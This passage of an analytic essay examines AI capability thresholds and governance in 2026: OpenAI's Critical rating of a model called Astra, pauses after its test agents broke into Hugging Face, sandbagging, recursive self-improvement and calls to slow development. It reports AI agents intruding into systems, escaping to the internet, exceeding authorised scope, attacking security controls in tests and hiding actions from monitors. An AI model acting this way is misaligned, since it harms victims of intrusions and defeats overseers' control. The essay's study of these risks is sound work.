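- given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

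In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and assessments by experts. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

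On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the work it covered. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked that revision to Astra's approach to the Critical level. The revision was still to come eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule that level out.

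On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release and planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The release began on 3 September.

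It is hard to say whether OpenAI did what its framework required. A strict reading of "halt further development" would have required all development of Astra to stop on 7 August. OpenAI stopped some of it and continued the rest under stricter rules. The company could answer that the duty to halt lasted only until it had specified adequate controls, and that it announced new controls on the same day as its doubts. It could add that it did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until September. The framework's wording allows for these defences, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to rule on them.

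### Whether "cannot rule out" shifted the burden of proof

OpenAI partly shifted the burden of proof. Before its tests were complete, it treated its own doubt about whether Astra was dangerous as a reason to hold back, and it accepted delays to its most valuable product. Under the usual default, it would have carried on until somebody showed that Astra was dangerous.

But OpenAI counted doubt against Astra only when judging what the model could do. The release also depended on whether the safeguards would work, which OpenAI judged itself. Its standard was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is far weaker than the near-certainty of safety that Taleb and colleagues demand. No company could have met their standard, but OpenAI's is loose enough to allow many different verdicts on the same evidence.

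OpenAI published some of that evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. In practice, similar attempts tend to fail together, and OpenAI has other defences, including automated filters and tighter limits on suspicious accounts.

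The company also gave the models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. With the usual safeguards disabled for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. A model can pass every test and still pose a small risk. If it behaves well in 300 tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would see about 100 attempts.

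OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level only 25 days after announcing that it could not rule this out, and began the release two days later. An if-then commitment is supposed to allow this, because a confirmed danger calls for safeguards rather than a ban. Like the biologists' moratorium on gene splicing in the 1970s, OpenAI's pause had a purpose and a way to end. But a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of what the company would do if the safeguards took two years.

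### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI held back training or releases several times between July and October 2026:

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same two developments |
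| Training of its most capable models | From September until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date when the news broke | Internal tests of whether the model kept within its limits |

OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. At the start of the month, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date and reported that it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect such limits. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, even when the two share a name.

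The break-in at Hugging Face, together with the evidence about Astra, led to OpenAI's first pauses, and another incident led to the September pause. No capability level was enough on its own to prompt any of the steps in the table. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached the Critical level, yet the break-in changed OpenAI's behaviour more than any earlier test result had. It also showed that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it thought most dangerous, and had left some other work with tools unmonitored.

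An optimist can fairly see this as the ordinary way technology becomes safer. An accident revealed a fault, people survived it, and the company strengthened its systems, much as de Havilland strengthened the Comet. Defenders of the threshold argument can reply that a model got out in September despite the improvements made in August. More importantly, people can only learn this way from accidents that leave them in control. OpenAI's pauses show that people were still in control of its systems in 2026.

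According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), during the September pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training without internet access on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on.

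On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a trial review earlier in the year had uncovered several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

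In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of defence. OpenAI contains models in closed environments during research. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. This approach relies less on identifying when a model becomes dangerous, because a company that applies strong controls to every advanced model can tolerate some error in that judgment. However, the controls cost money and slow down work on models that turn out to be harmless.

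### When models outgrow the tests

A capability level is only useful if someone can measure whether a model has reached it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it could not reliably distinguish a model slightly above that limit from one far above it. To extend the range, someone would have to design tasks that take a skilled person weeks.

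OpenAI had a similar difficulty with Astra. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, so the test could not measure how much further its abilities went. OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data included some of the answers. It built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In rating Astra Critical, OpenAI also relied on experts who had watched the model attack real software.

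Low scores can be misleading too. A model may do badly because its testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and someone else may later get better results from it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under its framework, OpenAI must then find a way round the deception or assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

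As models become too capable for the existing tests, companies can't rule out that each new model has reached a dangerous capability level. A company that takes precautions every time ends up applying its strictest rules to everything it builds, and the level no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. If the company stops taking precautions in these cases, the level offers no protection. Better tests would solve this, but in 2026 test designers were struggling to keep up with the models.

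Anthropic has responded by relying less on fixed tests. It says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is sensible up to a point, because a good argument can combine test results with evidence about monitoring and security. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Relying more on judgement therefore makes it more important who judges the risk.

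### Companies that judge themselves

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being dangerous too, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

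These people know the models better than anyone else, but their companies gain from a release and lose from a delay, while most of the people at risk are outsiders. Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more careful than the other developer. These conditions are reasonable, but if several companies followed them in turn, they could still end up with much weaker safeguards than any of them began with.

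In 2026, OpenAI gave its own model its most serious rating, delayed parts of its development and then held back the successor, though no law forced it to. These events do not support the most cynical view of self-regulation. However, OpenAI had just had a very public accident, and another would have been bad for business as well as for the world. Announcing that a model can break into well-defended systems is also a form of advertising. A company that was falling behind, and whose models had not yet caused any trouble, would be a better test of whether businesses can be trusted to apply their own rules.

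Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access and no reason to please the company. METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed, but they did not verify the repairs, so they could not tell the public whether the problem was solved. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

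None of these reviewers can stop a release, and the American state laws hold large developers to frameworks the developers write themselves. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that AI developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. He hoped voluntary commitments would first show regulators which rules were practical, and thought regulators might be able to start using the results in about two years.

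## The 2026 calls to slow down AI that builds AI

Anthropic and OpenAI apply their capability levels to one model at a time. In 2026 many people at these companies, including the chief executives, began to worry about how quickly new models were following one another. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and nobody knew how fast progress would be once they did most of it.

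This matters to the threshold argument because trial and error takes time. Suppose testers need six months to find a serious fault in a new model. If a new generation appears once a year, developers can fix the fault before they build on it. If one appears every two months, the faulty model will have helped to build three more generations, directly or through its successors, by the time testers find the fault.

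According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck. A company in a hurry could have AI systems review each other's code instead, but a fault they all shared might then go unnoticed.

The underlying threshold is the point at which new systems start to appear faster than people can check them. Automated research is an imperfect trigger for it, because AI could do all the research and progress could still be slow if improvements had become hard enough to find.

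### What would keep the loop going

People who expect rapid acceleration have a loop in mind:

1. Researchers find a better algorithm, which lets them train a more capable model on the same chips.
2. The new model does more of the research than the old one could.
3. With that help, researchers find the next improvement sooner.
4. They train another model, and the cycle starts again.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why this need not happen. Each improvement makes AI better at research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. With the number of researchers and chips held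 fixed, progress speeds up by itself only if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes people and AI find improvements more than 1 per cent faster. If the speed-up is smaller, growth gradually fades.

They split this condition into three numbers whose product has to exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. They put the return at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. On their figures, tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 7 points. The loop would sustain itself if a 7-point gain tripled research effort without extra people or chips, which is about 15 per cent more research effort per point.

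Their estimate of the actual figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research.

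The gap is less reassuring than it looks, because 9 per cent is an average and the return seems to be rising. If the models had given no help over the first seven points, and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine, the return over those nine would be 15 per cent.

The threshold is uncertain too. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. Using that estimate in their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be strong enough. Research effort has probably been growing faster as well, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but we can't yet use it to determine whether we have passed the threshold.

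A strong loop could also stall. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of computation and AI helps to improve only one, even eliminating that stage's computation would only halve the total. A shortage of chips for experiments or of good training data could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve quickly at work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics, but slowly at messier tasks. That would limit the effect on the economy, but AI might still improve quickly at hacking, because a program can also check whether an attack has worked.

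### Measuring automation from inside

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing 80 per cent of its code, The Next Web reported. According to another Anthropic figure, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of lines each engineer added to the company's code per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much faster a project goes. If writing code took a quarter of a project's time, and AI did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, the project would go only about a third faster. AI could also help with the other three quarters, but counting lines of code would not measure how much.

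Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be useful. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, and is much weaker evidence of how many more discoveries the company makes.

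Tests of AI on research tasks give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Claude's judgement also seems to be improving. When Anthropic compared its decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Low pass rates are weak evidence about later models, because a system that can do nine steps of a ten-step project may score no better than one that can do five, even if its successor can do all ten.

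In August 2025, before most of this evidence arrived, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Even 8 per cent is high enough to justify preparing for a threshold that might remove the chance to correct mistakes.

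### What each call asks for, and until when

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed the statement.

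This is close to the pure form of the threshold argument, because developers would have to wait until scientists agreed it was safe to proceed. It therefore shares a problem with Taleb's requirement of near-certainty: scientists may never agree about the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build. The ban would also need a trigger. If automated research could cover the last stretch to superintelligence in a few months, someone would have to specify how close to it developers may come.

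"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, asks for much less. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI development may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, but didn't want a pause.

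Dean Ball, who opposes pauses and bans, also signed. By then he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He said he didn't know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that having no plan for doing it would be negligent. As with if-then commitments, people could sign without agreeing on how likely the danger was.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signatories had conceded too much to reach that agreement. Some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, and others put it above 90. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate and had won more signatures. He is probably right, but the signatories have still not agreed on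 what evidence would make them use the tools they are asking for.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a September post quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

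Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the longest case for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with what he hopes AI will do, such as curing most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Amodei had become convinced that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that more powerful agents of that kind might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

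The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safeguards and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
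- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, a pause of about that length is also best in some cases, but only after a system capable of superintelligence exists. Amodei wants the time beforehand because he thinks researchers can already learn a great deal about alignment from today's models.

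| Call | What it asks for | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Asks for no slowdown yet |
| Pachocki's post | Voluntary slowdowns and international coordination | Slowdowns last until companies share safety standards |
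| Amodei's essay | Slower gains in capability, with outside evaluators | No fixed end, though he thinks a year or two would help |

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, is more exact. Developers would stop when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only once they had met certain safety thresholds. Its four versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. Amodei's plan has no rule for when to speed up again. He could answer that nobody yet knows which tests to require. If so, the evaluators could confirm that a company keeps its promises, but they couldn't say when it has done enough.

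In November, Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also objected to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. That criticism is fair for Jones's first model but not for Bostrom's, in which the risk falls as researchers work on it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that month that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path".

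### Noah Smith's change of mind

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and technological optimist, became more worried for a different reason. In 2023 he had argued that large language models would not destroy the human race because they could only talk. He thought they could kill people only by persuading them to destroy themselves or teaching them how.

Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that this was probably right about chatbots but wrong about the models behind them. Code is also a language, and models learn it more easily because a computer can check whether a program works. He had not foreseen that models would write and run software with little human help, which lets them act on anything that software controls.

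One of Smith's examples is farm machinery, nearly all of which runs on software in rich countries. He expects AI to write that software before long. If it failed in ten years, there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which developers learned a new programming tool with or without AI help. Those who had help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about what they had just done. So people may lose the skill to correct AI's mistakes even if progress never accelerates. But Smith doesn't rank this danger first, because he expects there to be many competing AI systems, so people could ask one to repair what another had broken.

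He worries most about a terrorist using AI to design lethal viruses and hack into automated laboratories that could make them, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible. This danger would come before fully superhuman AI, from a system that did what its user wanted. He still thinks a fully superhuman AI would probably live peacefully alongside people, and an army of killer robots seems remote to him.

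Automated AI research is therefore not Smith's threshold, and slowing it would help with his main worry only if people used the extra time to work on defences. He shares Amodei's concern about human oversight. He expects competition to push people out of any work where data is plentiful, computers can check the results and nothing physical slows things down, and AI research meets most of these conditions.

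### Those who were not persuaded

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, favours continued progress and doubts that governments will do much to delay it. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he cites AI's enormous promise, the record of social media regulation, political polarisation, competition with China, and an administration he thinks incapable of a major governance effort. He also doesn't expect companies to hold back voluntarily. Like Cowen, he is mostly predicting that a slowdown won't happen rather than arguing that one would be wrong. But he concedes that the July letter, the hacking and public anger about data centres might cause one.

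Elon Musk backed Amodei but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding a model back protects customers, and a company can do it alone. It does much less about automated research, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

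President Trump objects on economic and national grounds. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that people have to watch. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told a reporter he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its term for AI.

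Others accept the danger but distrust the people warning of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thinks the industry should not regulate itself. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. This is a reason to let someone outside the industry decide on a slowdown, and Amodei wants laws as well as voluntary steps.

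### If only one side holds back

Most of the people calling for a slowdown accept that no company or country can achieve one alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing the same prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. Countries face it too, and a small calculation shows that one country acting alone can gain little time.

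Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If they stop while the Chinese carry on, they lose their lead after six months. If they go at half speed, they lose it after a year, by which time they are six months behind where they would have been. Either way, slowing down without their rivals gives them only as much extra time as their lead. Amodei's year or two would require a longer lead or a rival that also slowed down.

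He tries to address both. He says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying. These measures might lengthen the lead, but they could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

The objection also assumes that winning the race would benefit the winner, which it would not if neither country could control the system it was building. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, fears that "no nation will win". Two governments that both believed this would each prefer to stop, as long as the other did. Their problem would then be trust, which is easier to solve than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Trump and his officials,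 however, evidently think that one country can win.

Trust requires each side to be able to check what the other is doing. Inspectors could look for the largest training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But automated research may consist of many small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. Inspectors who looked only at those runs would miss most of the work. Amodei's evaluators could see much more, because they would work inside the company.

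The more AI speeds up AI research, the stricter verification has to be. If the speedup is small, a country that cheats for three months gains about three months, and rough checks may be enough. If it is large, the same three months could give the country a decisive advantage. Verification would then be most difficult when a slowdown matters most, which is a good reason to develop it early, as the July letter calls for.

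Models that anyone can download and run make coordination even harder. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post in support of the letter, argues that only government can restrain companies that must justify huge valuations and pay off their debts. It also praises the companies that release downloadable models, because otherwise two powerful firms would control access to AI. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because no government can slow down what people do with a capable model once it is on thousands of private computers.

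### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's third step depends mostly on the United States and China. In September 2026, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November.

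The incident channel would be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that it is unclear how either government could now convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. But according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was not yet working in mid-November, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. The two governments also planned to share ways of testing advanced models before release, which could help them agree on standards later.

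Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and had to stay ahead in AI.

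The military understanding does little about automated research, because AI systems could design their successors without supervision even if a human approved every missile launch. By late November, the two governments had announced nothing that would slow that research or let either inspect the other's laboratories. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve such talks. But Chan still thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

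## The objection that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI would take decades to transform the world, even after a leap inside the laboratories. Most people who want to slow automated AI research assume the transformation would follow soon. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they compare it to electricity and the internet. If they are right, the threshold argument fails at its fourth premise, because AI could go on improving without taking away the chance to correct mistakes.

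### Why better models change the world slowly

Researchers invent better AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations gradually reorganise their work around the products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in products or in how people work.

One of their examples is a tool that Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had spotted. People often discover errors like this only by using a product in real conditions, which takes time.

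The risk of harmful mistakes also limits how fast a product can improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

Adoption can be slower still. Electric generators had little effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

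Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that software can reach billions of devices overnight by distinguishing between having access to a product and using it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

### Capability and power

People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power over their surroundings, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that power is what matters, and that AI should be compared with people using AI rather than with people on their own.

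Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. As they describe it, the fear is that greater capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence mostly assume that AI will gain that power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining that power.

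They would do this with methods from other kinds of engineering. Suppose a firm lets an AI system pay its bills. It could cap each payment at $1,000, make every payment reversible for a day, and have a simple program freeze the account if spending suddenly tripled. Nobody would have to match the system's intelligence or know its goals. Nobody would have to approve every payment either. Requiring approval would waste most of the benefit, and reviewers would soon approve payments without checking them.

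They also expect AI systems to earn trust in stages. If a robot robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly, it would never be allowed to run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. This is reasonable when detection is possible, but defenders of the threshold argument worry about systems whose deception people can't detect.

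Chess is an awkward case for this objection, because a person using the best chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people who use simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring human forecasting close to the best possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant forecasting by unaided brains, since people forecast better with better polls and training. This answers his objection for election forecasting, but speed helps a hacker a great deal, so hacking may be more like chess, where computers far outperform people.

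### Why they distrust estimates of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not base policy on published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck, but they say there is neither a useful record of similar cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophe. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, often orders of magnitude apart. The effects of restricting AI are also uncertain, because a restriction might even make a catastrophe more likely.

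They also argue, on political grounds, that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent has to persuade others before restricting what they may build.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade would be different, because no observation made now could show whether the war will happen.

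The asteroid comparison supports doing research, but it is a poor argument against restrictions. Astronomers had years to measure the asteroid's path, and nothing people did in the meantime made a collision more likely. AI companies, however, are building more capable systems while researchers are still trying to find out whether such systems are dangerous. If researchers might find out too late, their uncertainty is a reason to slow down.

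### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience over restrictions on AI, partly because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email might be used for marketing or for stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers protect people whether a person or a model wrote the message. Restrictions would also have to become harsher as training got cheaper. If they worked, much of the economy would depend on a few models, and a single flaw could affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

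The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which names three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- it acts on harm that people expect but nobody has demonstrated;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
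- it bypasses the normal process of making laws.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. One of their warnings comes from the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking.

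By these criteria, the compute laws in California, New York and Illinois are fairly ordinary, because legislatures passed them and they mostly require companies to disclose and report. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept voluntary testing of models before release, because it can give defenders time to prepare.

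"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can impose a restriction alone. This is also a problem for the paper's position, because if governments are too disorganised to protect hospitals and power grids, the choice may be between a poor restriction and very little protection of any kind.

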